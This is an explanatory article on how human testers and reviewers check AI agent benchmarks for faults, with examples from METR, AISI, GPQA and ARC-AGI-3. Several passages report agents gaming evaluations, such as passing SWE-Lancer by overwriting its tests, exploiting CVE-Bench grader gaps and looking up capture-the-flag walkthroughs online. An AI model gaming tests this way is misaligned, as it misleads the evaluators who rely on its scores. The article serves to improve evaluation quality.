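# How human experts check AI evaluation environments, and how reliable their checks are

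## What can be wrong with an AI evaluation, and who checks it?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Researchers usually assemble these tests into benchmarks, which are collections of tasks for comparing systems. Older benchmarks consist mostly of questions with fixed answers. Many newer ones test AI agents, models that act over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent might have to repair a program, cancel a flight or break into a vulnerable server, and software then checks whether it succeeded. AI companies cite the scores when they release a model, and as Kang (2025) observed in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, the quality of benchmarks has started to affect policy too.

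Such a score measures ability only if the test works. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, once asked outside contributors for tasks on which success or failure would reflect ability rather than a bug, a loophole or an unintended difficulty. Few task writers manage this alone, so developers recruit people to attempt the tasks, try to exploit them and read through them before anyone relies on the results.

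### The parts of an evaluation environment

Human experts check the evaluation environment, which is the whole setting in which an agent attempts a task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four interlocking parts: the instructions, the software, the grader that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the reference solution, which is the task author's own working answer. Terms vary a good deal, and many authors use "environment" for the software alone, "tests" or "verifier" for the grader, and "oracle" for the reference solution. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam and counts the limits on time, memory and processing power as a separate part, because a correct solution that runs out of memory still fails.

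Suppose an engineer wants to test whether an agent can carry out an SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the website runs them by mistake. The engineer builds a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the solver must find a hidden string, the flag, in a vulnerable system. Here the system is a booking site for an imaginary hotel.

The instructions read: "A hotel's booking site runs on the machine *hotel*. Get into the manager's account, find the flag and save it in /work/flag.txt. You have one hour." The software is two sealed-off virtual computers, one running the site and its database, the other giving the agent a command line and the usual tools. The grader is a short script that runs after the agent stops and compares the file's contents with the flag in the answer key. The reference solution is another script, a dozen lines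 long. It enters a fragment of database code in the username box, which makes the database skip the password check. It then opens the manager's private notes and copies the flag into the file.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for trusting the result of such a test. Task validity means that a solver can do the task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Outcome validity means that the grader's verdict on whether the solver did the task is correct.

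Task validity means that a solver does the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the solver did the task. Anyone who reads a score as a measure of ability assumes that a solver gets a pass if and only if it has the ability, which follows only if both conditions hold.

Each equivalence can fail in two ways. The hotel's grader may pass an agent that never found the flag (V without S), which is a false pass, or fail an agent that did find it (S without V), which is a false fail. The task may also let an agent reach the flag without any skill at injection (S without A), or prevent a skilled agent from reaching it (A without S). In these two cases the grader is correct, but the score is still misleading. Zhu and colleagues use the terms more broadly, counting shortcuts as a source of false positives and impossible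 tasks as a source of false negatives.

These definitions describe an ideal. Ability comes in degrees, and a capable solver sometimes fails a sound task. The distinction between task validity and outcome validity is also not always clear. For example, an agent that does nothing passes part of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Zhu and colleagues first present this as a failure of task validity, but later list the same flaw under their checks for outcome validity.

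### Classes of fault

The hotel challenge would be unfair if its instructions didn't name the file where the agent must save the flag. An agent could break in, print the flag on the screen, and still fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where a task asked for a script without specifying where to put it, but the tests looked in one particular place. Misleading instructions also lower scores. If an engineer wrongly wrote that the weakness was in the booking form, good solvers would spend an hour on the wrong page.

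Broken software also lowers scores. For example, the hotel's website might start before its database is ready, crash on its first request and stay down. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem from converting existing benchmarks to a common format. In four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark for AI assistants, the converted version never triggered the simulated events the grader was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did.

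An over-strict grader rejects work that satisfies the instructions. For example, most command-line tools end a saved file with an invisible line break, so if the hotel's grader requires an exact match, it will mark the right flag wrong because of the line break. Shi and colleagues found a programming task whose grader required particular internal labels and log wording that the instructions never mentioned.

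Whether to blame the grader or the instructions for such a case is often a matter of taste, and Buchanan and colleagues classify both as a mismatch between instruction and verification. In their example, a task about speeding up a database query, the grader required the database file to stay identical byte for byte. The maintainers kept the requirement and added it to the instructions. They could have relaxed the grader instead, but that would have changed the task.

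When the answer key is wrong, everyone who does the work properly fails. If the engineer changes a hyphen in the hotel's flag to an underscore but forgets to update the key, honest solvers score zero on that task, and only someone who happened to submit the outdated flag could pass. Buchanan and colleagues report that human reviewers caught an incorrect reference answer in LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, after an automated audit had missed it.

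Other faults push scores up. Suppose the hotel site generates a new flag each time it starts. The engineer cannot store a fixed answer, so he has the grader check only that the file contains something of the form FLAG{...}. An agent can then write FLAG{hello} and pass. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on real web vulnerabilities, had a subtler version of this fault, which Zhu and colleagues helped to repair. In one type of injection, the attacker makes the database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by placing the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed it.

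A leaked answer also raises scores. The engineer may have left the setup script, which contains the flag, on the agent's machine, or a previous player may have published a walkthrough. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag challenges. They call this solution contamination and distinguish it from grader gaming, where a model exploits a gap in the scoring.

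A leak is one kind of shortcut, a way to pass without the ability that the task should measure. The hotel could have a shortcut with no leak and no fault in the grader. If the manager's notes open for anyone who types their address, an agent can collect the genuine flag without attempting an injection. CVE-Bench contained a similar shortcut. Agents had to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, and the grader recorded whether anything had contacted that server. An agent on the same internal network could contact it directly. The benchmark's developers became suspicious when agents kept passing this part in trial runs.

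A matching flag therefore doesn't show how the agent got it. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the step-by-step records of 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges. They could trace between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark, to a demonstrated attack. Some of the rest were also legitimate. Human experts examined 127 flags that had first appeared in a model's own reasoning and judged that the model had worked out 115 of them, recalled nine from training, guessed one and taken one from a leak, with one unclear.

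Not every unplanned route is a shortcut. An agent that breaks into the hotel's website through a flaw the engineer never noticed has shown real skill, though perhaps not at SQL injection. Whether the pass should count depends on whether the score is meant to show that the agent can perform an SQL injection or that it can break into a website. The same question arises when an agent fails because it took an unplanned route. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a booking task and failed the evaluation as written, though the company considers the result better for the customer.

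The last class of fault is difficulty that comes from confusion or luck. For example, the manager's notes might sit under one of 200 equally plausible page names, with no clue to the right one. If an hour allows fifty tries, a solver who performs the injection flawlessly still passes only one time in four. This lowers the average score and makes individual results close to random. Luck can also raise scores, for instance if the flag is a three-digit number and the agent can submit unlimited guesses.

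Failure on a confusing task looks much like failure on a hard one. Shi and colleagues selected tasks that leading models mostly failed and found that these included broken tasks as well as hard ones. If a strong model never passes a task in many attempts, Anthropic advises treating the task as probably broken.

Errors that raise scores do not reliably cancel errors that lower them. In a benchmark of 100 tasks where ten are impossible and another ten can be passed by any agent, an agent that can solve half of the remaining 80 scores 50, which is correct. But an agent that can solve 90% of them scores 82, and one that can solve 20% scores 26, so the benchmark shows a gap of 56 points between these two agents when the true gap is 70. Real shortcuts would distort the comparison further, because only some agents find them.

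### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into a list of concrete checks, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building tests. Ten checks concern task validity. Developers use them to check, among other things, whether the prompt gives the tools' versions, whether they clear away leftovers from earlier tasks, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. In one check, developers look for odd patterns in trial runs, such as agents failing easy tasks, which suggests that those tasks are impossible, or succeeding only on hard ones, which suggests a shortcut.

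Another twenty checks concern outcome validity, and which of them apply depends on the type of grader. If the grader searches a reply for the right phrase, the developer should make sure that "not X" does not pass for "X" and that an agent cannot pass by listing every possible answer. If the grader compares the final state of a system with a target, the target should include every state that a successful solution could produce, and the grader should also check the things that should not have changed. The remaining thirteen checks cover reporting, since developers should disclose any faults they cannot remove.

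The checklist helps find faults, but its score doesn't reflect how serious they are. Each satisfied check earns one point and the score is the average, so a fatal flaw lowers it as much as a trivial one. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues still give it 80 out of 100 for task validity on the project website for their paper, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

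### Pilot players, red-teamers and reviewers

What a human checker can find depends heavily on what they know beforehand. A pilot player attempts the task without knowing the solution. An expert red-teamer is a specialist who tries to pass the test by some route other than the intended one (elsewhere in AI, red-teaming usually means attacking a model rather than a test). A reviewer inspects the instructions, the grader and the reference solution and judges whether they agree.

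| Role | Knows | Does | Can find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot player | What the AI agent will know: the instructions and the tools | Tries to solve the task honestly | Missing or misleading instructions, broken software, an over-strict grader, confusion | Leaks, shortcuts, a grader that checks too little |
| Expert red-teamer | The agent's view and, depending on the arrangement, the grader's code | Tries to pass without doing the intended work | Leaks, shortcuts, guessable answers, a grader that checks too little | Unclear instructions, a grader that rejects unusual but correct work |
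| Reviewer | Everything, including the reference solution | Compares the parts with one another | Mismatches between instructions and grader, a wrong answer key, thin tests | Faults that show only when the software runs, assumptions shared with the author |

In the hotel challenge, a pilot player who performs the injection and saves the real flag will pass even if the grader would also have accepted FLAG{hello}, so the pass doesn't expose that fault. If the answer key is wrong, the pilot player sees a rejection but cannot tell whether the key or the solution is at fault. A reviewer can settle that by comparing the key with the site's actual flag. The guide to testing tasks in METR's *Quality Assurance* includes an easy check for some of the faults a pilot player would miss. The tester submits an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and confirms that each gets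 the score it should.

All of these jobs resemble older practices in other fields. Examination boards try out new questions on candidates before the questions count towards a mark. Game studios watch newcomers play unfinished games, and software companies have had colleagues inspect one another's code line by line since the 1970s. The closest precedent is test-solving in security contests. In a guide to writing capture-the-flag challenges, Venax (2025) tells authors to have other players solve each challenge first and to remove any step that requires pure guessing. Venax also tells them to look for unintended solutions during this phase, because a player may use a ten-line script to get past the ten steps the author expected everyone to follow.

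### Why a working reference solution is not enough

A task still needs a pilot player even if its author has written a solution, but the solution is a useful test. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, to prove that the task is solvable and show that the graders work. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks, admits a task only if its reference solution passes every time. Running the solution rules out software that never starts and a grader that rejects everything. It also exposes a wrong answer key, provided that the script fetches the flag from the site instead of writing out the expected string.

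But it proves only that some sequence of commands satisfies the grader, not that anyone could work out that sequence from the instructions. The hotel engineer's script goes straight to the username box, contains the address of the manager's notes, and saves the flag in the right file without a line break. The task could have three faults: the instructions omit the file name, the notes are at a random address, and the grader rejects line breaks. The script would still pass once the engineer added the new address, but a new solver would run into all three faults.

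Tu and colleagues use two ideas from psychology and economics to explain why task authors miss flaws in their own tasks. One is solution fixation, in which people anchor on the first answer that works. The other is the curse of knowledge, which makes it hard for people to imagine not knowing what they know. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, add that domain experts, who are the best qualified to write hard tasks, are the least likely to spell out their assumptions.

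The check weakens further when the grader and the solution come from the same source. ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, compares an agent's output with that of a reference program. In one task, the instructions named a file of heart recordings sampled at 1000 hertz, but the reference program read a different file, sampled at 100 hertz. The reference program would almost certainly pass despite this error, because its output would be compared with itself. A solver who followed the instructions would have analysed different data from the reference program. Tu and colleagues found the discrepancy after several rounds of human review had missed it.

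Automated task-writing builds in this dependence. The pipeline behind *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, runs the reference solution, records which files it changed and derives the tests from those changes. Where necessary, it adjusts the instructions to specify what the tests examine. This helps, but a valid solution that leaves the files in a different state may still fail. *FACET* (2026) describes a system that generates the instructions, solution and grader from a single specification, then checks that an empty attempt scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. The first check would catch a grader that rewards doing nothing. A mistaken assumption in the specification could pass both checks, because the instructions, solution and grader would all share it.

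When someone new to the task solves it, that is stronger evidence than a successful run of the author's script, because the solver does not share the author's assumptions. It shows that the instructions, tools and time were enough for at least one skilled person. rCTF's *During the CTF*, a guide for contest organisers, treats one team's solve as enough to accept that a challenge is possible. Even so, the solver may have guessed the right reading of an ambiguous sentence or used a shortcut without realising it. Failure is even harder to interpret, because a capable person may fail either because the task is hard or because it is broken. The author's script is easier to reuse. Buchanan and colleagues can rerun it automatically on every proposed repair, whereas a pilot player who has solved the task once already knows the answer.

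## Who is recruited, and under what conditions do they work?

The meaning of a newcomer's success or failure depends on their expertise. If a penetration tester, someone companies hire to break into their own systems, solves the hotel challenge, that is good evidence that the challenge is fair. If a receptionist with no training solves it, the task probably has a shortcut. Nobody expects the receptionist to succeed, but if the penetration tester fails, the engineer should look for a fault.

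### Specialists or the general public

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, recruits from the general public. Its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. The foundation claims that people can solve these games with no training, so ordinary people are suitable testers. For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, 486 people from a wide range of occupations tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco.

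METR needs professionals because it rates its tasks by how long a skilled person takes to complete them. The professionals' results form a human baseline, the measured human performance that readers use to interpret an AI's score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes these testers as specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

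METR does not insist on qualifications, however. According to its recruitment advert, *Contractor Software Engineers*, it judges applicants on a paid sample task that takes between 15 minutes and eight hours. The task is better evidence of skill than a CV, but it may also favour people who are suited to METR's way of setting tasks. Those people could have no trouble with a convention that would stop an equally good engineer.

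Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions for GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions published in 2023. Two other experts in the same field then tried each question, as did three skilled people from other fields, who could search the web. The experts' results tested one half of task validity, whether the right knowledge was enough to answer a question, and the outsiders' results tested the other half, whether that knowledge was necessary. The outsiders got 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

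The experts got only 65% right. The other 35% of answers could reflect faulty questions or the experts' own mistakes. The organisers read the experts' comments and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had described making an error. Counting those answers as agreement raised the rate to 74%, and the rest remained in dispute.

Agreement didn't prove that a question was sound either. One GPQA physics question contained a misused term and a wrong coefficient. The first expert to check it answered wrongly, blamed carelessness and said they liked the question. The second noticed the misused term, but GPQA allowed only one revision, after the first expert's check, so the error stayed in.

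Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) scored 48% on a set of chemistry questions and 38% on a set of biology questions. The institute recruited people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist could easily answer a sound question about laboratory technique wrongly, so these scores alone don't show how many questions are faulty.

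### Insiders and outsiders

The ARC Prize Foundation first tests its games on the developers' colleagues, who are the easiest testers to find. Gregory Kamradt, its president, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that each game begins as a half-page description, which everyone on the team can criticise. The developer then builds the game and asks colleagues to play it. Colleagues who read the description already know the idea behind the game, so they can find bugs but can't show whether a stranger would work out the rules. The foundation can test that only in the next stage, with players who have never seen the game.

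METR also uses insiders to check that tasks can be done and outsiders to set the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues had someone complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. Many of these successful attempts came from METR's own staff or followed looser procedures, so they left them out of the baseline. A staff member's success shows that the task can be done, but it is weaker evidence that the written instructions are sufficient, because staff may know things about METR's tasks that the instructions leave out.

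Such background knowledge can greatly reduce the time a task takes. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors five real repair jobs from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those rates, a repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes would take a competent outsider between 50 minutes and three hours. If an organiser bases the time limit on a maintainer's speed, capable outsiders will fail a task that is otherwise sound.

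### What testers are told and what they may use

Careful organisers give human testers the same information as the AI. If the hotel engineer tells a pilot player that "it's the login form", the player's success no longer shows that the instructions are sufficient. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players received the same short prompt as the models and a list of the available actions. The organisers never mentioned the foundation or AI testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its human testers generally have the same instructions and tools as its AI agents, and compares the testers to new employees or freelancers.

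METR allowed its contractors to use the internet but not language models, and it recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. Some used AI tools anyway, and Kwa and colleagues discarded those attempts. The contractors could use AI on a separate set of machine-learning research tasks, and the researchers warn that the human scores on those tasks may be too high. A person who solves a task with AI help still shows that it can be solved, but the result is a poor measure of what people can do unaided.

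How a task is presented also affects people's accuracy. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people the same 960 questions about images under four conditions, varying whether the image appeared for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the viewer liked, and whether the question came before or after it. Average accuracy differed by 14 percentage points between the best and worst conditions, and by 24 on one benchmark. Of the 20 AI models tested, 13 scored higher than the humans did in the hardest condition for people, compared with six in the easiest.

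Even in the easiest condition, people did not perform as well as they could. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score was 99%, but Kang and colleagues measured at most 61%. The comparison is rough because they used a sample of the questions and a different answer format. They suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen. An organiser who had only these results might have discarded good questions because the testers couldn't zoom in.

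Time limits can mislead in a similar way, though they probably explain few of the failures on ARC-AGI-3. Players had a 90-minute session, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes on one game and a cutoff at 30. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so at least half of the failures ended long before either limit. Those players may have given up as much because of the pay as because of the game.

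### How pay changes what a failure means

ARC-AGI-3 players received between $115 and $140 for a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Some rushed through the games with little effort, abandoning hard ones to solve more easy ones. The foundation thinks they misunderstood the incentive, but it seems to me that they understood it, since solving an easy game earned the same $5 as solving a hard one.

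The bonus came to $37 an hour at the median time for a successful attempt, about eight minutes, and $12 an hour for a game that took 25 minutes.

The foundation excluded these sessions from its analysis. That was reasonable, because a player who skips a game after a minute or two provides no evidence that it is unsolvable. But excluding sessions also removes failures from the record, so it matters who decides and when. Without criteria set in advance, an organiser could decide that a player wasn't trying after seeing that the player had failed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to register their exclusion criteria before the study, with examples of violations, and to watch for warning signs as the data come in, such as very fast completions or identical answers.

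METR paid much more and ran into a similar problem. It advertised $100 an hour, plus a success bonus of $50 for each hour the task took testers on average. The fastest successful tester earned another $100 for each of those hours. Kwa and colleagues concluded that their payment scheme had encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

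The advertised rates give contractors a financial reason to leave a task they are stuck on and start a new one. Suppose a contractor is stuck on a task that takes four hours on average, and believes five more hours would give a 25% chance of success. The success bonus is $200, so each of those hours would earn an expected $10 on top of the basic rate. A new one-hour task with a 90% chance of success would earn an expected bonus of $45 for the hour.

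As a result, a failed attempt at a METR task is weak evidence that the task is faulty. Kwa and colleagues timed the tasks using only successful attempts, partly because many failures seemed to come from boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias if some people failed for reasons that would also affect an AI, such as a task that requires guessing. A scheme that rewards giving up makes such faults harder to spot.

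Better motivation could also change how people compare with AI. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what would follow if well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have a time horizon of only about 36 minutes on one measure that compares its success with people's. The estimated date for AI reaching human level would move much less, from early to late 2026.

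GPQA paid both writers and testers by results. Writers earned more when other experts answered correctly and when outsiders answered wrongly. If GPQA had rewarded only the outsiders' wrong answers, a writer could have earned the bonus with a wrong answer key. The outsiders received large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question, so their low score is fairly good evidence that the questions were hard for them.

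### What studies fail to report

Readers can make these judgements only if they know how the organisers ran the test. In a 2025 position paper, Wei and colleagues argued that human baselines must become more rigorous and transparent before they can support meaningful comparisons between people and AI. The audit by Kang and colleagues found that, of 101 papers introducing benchmarks of questions about images, 52 reported no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one paper stated a time limit. The researchers point out that the missing details don't prove the studies were careless, but nobody can now check whether they were.

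*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, would fill most of these gaps. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the organisers recruited them, the testing conditions, the resources available and any differences between their test and the AI's. The standard should also include pay, given its effects on METR's contractors.

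### More testers, more leaks

Extra testers give stronger evidence about whether a task is solvable, but each one is another person who could leak it. If, for example, half of all suitably skilled people can solve a task, a single tester will fail it half the time, but ten independent testers will all fail only about once in a thousand times. If each tester also has a 1% chance of leaking the solution, the chance of a leak is nearly 10% with ten testers and 33% with 40. After the first few testers, each additional one adds little evidence of solvability but almost as much risk as the one before.

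Public capture-the-flag contests come with a free human baseline, as Mahmoud Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), a talk about the institute's cyber tests. Hundreds of people may have tried a challenge, and the organisers often know how long the first solution took. However, the players' published walkthroughs can leak the answers to an AI.

AISI commissioned its own challenges before it began adapting public ones, mainly because it knew better than contest organisers which risks it wanted to study. Commissioned challenges have no crowd of previous players, so AISI has had to find people to attempt them and see how far they get. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI has timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite.

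For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates of how long a task should take, which cannot by themselves show that the task is broken.

The ARC Prize Foundation limits what each person sees. Its players came to a test centre, and each played about nine games, roughly 2% of the candidates. Outside researchers the foundation hired to build game-playing software saw only three games beforehand. The foundation has published 25 of the final 135 games. Lukas Donkers, one of the developers, told Push to Talk that if the private games leaked, AI companies could train their models on them. METR also keeps most of its tasks private, although its contractors see the ones they attempt.

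### Who can check the hardest tasks?

Hard tasks need more testers than easy ones, but organisers struggle to find even a few people to test them. If only one qualified person in ten can solve a task, ten independent testers will all fail it 35% of the time, even if nothing is wrong with it.

Cost is part of the reason. The attempts that Kwa and colleagues used took 2,529 hours, which would come to about $250,000 at the advertised rate, before bonuses. GPQA cost around $120,000 to produce, and its organisers found that pay was of limited help in recruiting, because people with deep expertise usually have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. In cybersecurity, Ghanem observed that the people who could build realistic simulated networks are busy defending real ones, and thought this was probably a good thing. Contest players cannot easily replace them, because much of a realistic attack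 is reconnaissance, which Ghanem considers too boring to ask contest players to do.

The longest tasks therefore get the least testing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. AISI has only a few human attempts at its six longest cyber tasks.

Organisers often resort to using task writers as checkers. GPQA's experts checked one another's questions, and METR's staff tried tasks at which no contractor had succeeded. Having colleagues check tasks is much better than having authors check their own, though colleagues in a small field may share blind spots.

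Writing for METR (2026), one of its study's main authors noted that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors METR had used. But recruiting engineers from AI companies means showing private test tasks to employees of the companies whose models the tasks are meant to evaluate.

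## How do pilot players show that a task can be solved?

The ARC Prize Foundation could find ten testers for a task more easily than METR or AISI could, because ARC-AGI-3 requires no expertise. The foundation believes its study of human players is the largest for any AI benchmark.

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player presses keys or clicks on cells, and nothing changes until the player acts. In one game, bp35, clicking on a green support removes it, and the player's piece rises when gravity points upwards. Nobody tells the player these rules or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

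ARC-AGI-3 deliberately omits instructions, which would be a fault in most tasks, because it tests how players manage without them. A reviewer therefore can't judge a game by comparing its instructions with its grader, so the developers have to watch strangers play it.

### Four stages of production

*ARC-AGI-3* describes the foundation's four production stages: specification, internal, external and done. In the specification stage, the team criticizes the written description, and in the internal stage, colleagues try the prototype. In the external stage, members of the public play the game. If enough of them finish it, the game is done and goes into the public set or one of two private sets. During production, the studio also runs automated checks for bugs and for levels that random play can beat.

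The foundation tested ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, on hundreds of people at a time, with two or three months between rounds. For ARC-AGI-3, it ran small sessions every Monday, Wednesday and Friday, so developers could change a confusing level and see new people try it within days. Developers usually had three or four games in progress at once, each at a different stage.

The organisers needed new people because each person could attempt a game only once. Players could restart their current level at any time but couldn't return to one they had completed. The foundation wanted to measure how well people and AI systems learn something new, and a second attempt would have shown only that someone could solve the game after practice. More than 1,200 people had already played preview games online, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30 Day Learnings*, but an online player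 may have practised or watched someone else play. The organisers could be much more confident that an attempt at the test centre was the player's first.

The 486 players made 2,893 attempts at the 414 candidate games, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept 135 of the games. The foundation's blog post about the study lists 458 participants, perhaps because it leaves out some of the sessions the foundation excluded for low effort.

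The totals work out to seven attempts per candidate game, although the paper says ten people attempted each game. Part of the gap may arise because an attempt counted only if it involved more than 30 actions and ended before the 30-minute cutoff. Taken literally, this rule excludes people who gave up almost immediately and people who ran out of time. Excluding them makes the games look easier than they were, but it can't make an unsolved game look solved.

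### Where players get stuck

A game passes the external stage if at least two people, playing independently, finish every level. If it fails, the developer starts the revision by looking at the share of players who completed each level. A sharp drop from one level to the next is often a sign of an unclear rule or an unintended jump in difficulty.

The published results for the 25 public games contain several such drops. In cd82, eight of 11 players finished all six levels and the other three completed no more than two, so the foundation blames a steep start rather than the difficulty of the game as a whole. In su15, three of 13 players finished all nine levels and nobody else completed more than four. Three players got stuck on the fifth level, so a developer should look there first. In bp35, by contrast, only two of 14 players finished, but another four completed eight of the nine levels.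 Those four had evidently understood most of the rules, and may have lacked the time or patience for the last level.

These counts show where players stop but not why, so the developers also watch video replays. A player who keeps clicking on an object that does nothing has probably misunderstood a rule. The developers could make the rule's effect more visible or add an easier level to introduce it. A player who uses the right objects in the wrong order has probably understood the rule, but the level may require too long a plan.

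Replays can still be ambiguous. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, point out that someone who pushes an object repeatedly may be experimenting, carrying out a plan or clinging to a mistaken belief. They asked people to think aloud while playing the public games, and collected 144 successful attempts by 64 players. One bp35 player explained that they had taken an object for a Mario-style teleport pipe, and gave up the idea when it didn't behave like one. A silent replay would have shown the player's moves but not this reasoning. However, the researchers told players to put detailed commentary ahead of speed, so a developer using this method would need other players to find out how long a game normally takes.

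### How hard can a game be and still pass?

Two successes out of ten is a low bar. Suppose a share *p* of people can solve a game, and ten people chosen at random attempt it separately. The chance that nobody solves it is (1 − *p*)^10, and the chance that exactly one person does is 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9. The game passes in every other case, so its chance of passing is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^10 − 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9

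| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 24% |
| 10% | 26% | 60% |
| 20% | 62% | 95% |
| 30% | 85% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

The last column applies to a game that the developer revises twice without making it any easier, with ten new players each time.

The rule is a good test of whether a game can be solved, because an impossible game never passes, however often the developer resubmits it. It is less reliable as a test of whether a game is easy for people, which is the foundation's description of the rule, because a game that nine in ten people can't solve still has about a one in four chance of passing when first submitted.

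The share of very hard games in the finished benchmark depends on what the developers submit. If they submit 100 games that half of people can solve and 100 that only a tenth can solve, about 99 of the first group and 26 of the second will pass. The very hard games would then make up about a fifth of those accepted. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on LessWrong, makes this argument about ARC-AGI-2, which had a similar rule. More than 300 of its candidate tasks failed, which suggests that many candidates were very hard and that some of those got in by luck. According to the post, it would have been more reassuring if every candidate had passed.

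The argument also applies to ARC-AGI-3, but it is hard to say how far. The foundation left out 279 of its 414 candidate games, and it may have dropped some for resembling other games, not because people couldn't solve them.

A hard game is more likely to reach two solutions if more people play it, and the public games had between 10 and 54 plays each. Two of bp35's 14 players solved it. If the foundation had stopped after ten players, and the two solvers were equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence, the game would have had a 49% chance of passing. For sp80, which two of 12 players solved, the figure is 68%. lp85 passed clearly, with 15 of its 54 players solving it, and its 28% solve rate is the most reliable because it had the most players. Even so, a game with that solve rate would fail an ordinary ten-player test 19% of the time.

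Across the public set, players finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The foundation intended the public games to be easier than the private ones.

These figures probably understate what people can do. The foundation's pay scheme gave players little reason to persist with a hard game, and many of those who failed still completed most of the levels. Under a stricter rule, the foundation would have rejected some good games. If it had required five solvers out of ten, a game that half of people can solve would have failed 38% of the time. The lenient rule is reasonable for showing that untrained people can solve each game, but it doesn't show that most of them can.

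### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation's claim that ARC-AGI-3 is "100% solvable by humans" means that, for each game, at least two of about ten members of the public finished every level on their first attempt. It doesn't mean that a typical person can solve any given game, or that any one person can solve all 135. Nobody tried more than a small fraction of them. The figure was bound to be 100%, because the foundation revised or left out every game that would have lowered it.

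At the benchmark's launch, the foundation compared this 100% with AI scores below 1%. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", a term for adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. This is largely fair as a criticism of the comparison, because the human figure combines the successes of a group, while each AI score belongs to a single system and also depends on how many actions it used. But the criticism doesn't affect whether the games can be solved, and a careful organiser should remove games that people couldn't solve. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the 100% as an average human score. The commenter put that average at between 40% and 80%. The 42% finish rate on the public games is compatible with this estimate, since a score would also give some credit to people who completed only the early levels.

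Results for groups and individuals also differ widely on similar benchmarks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that at least two people solved each task within two attempts. But the average person scored 66%, according to an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, and the LessWrong post estimates that the average was at most 53% on the tasks used to rank AI systems. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles based on analogies, 96% of the tasks in one set of results and 93.5% in another were solved by at least two people, but only 69% and 58% of individual answers, respectively, were correct.

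Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks had several parts, and according to the LessWrong post, a person counted as a solver after getting one part right. ARC-AGI-3 is stricter in this respect because each solver must finish every level, so solvers are much less likely to have succeeded by lucky guessing.

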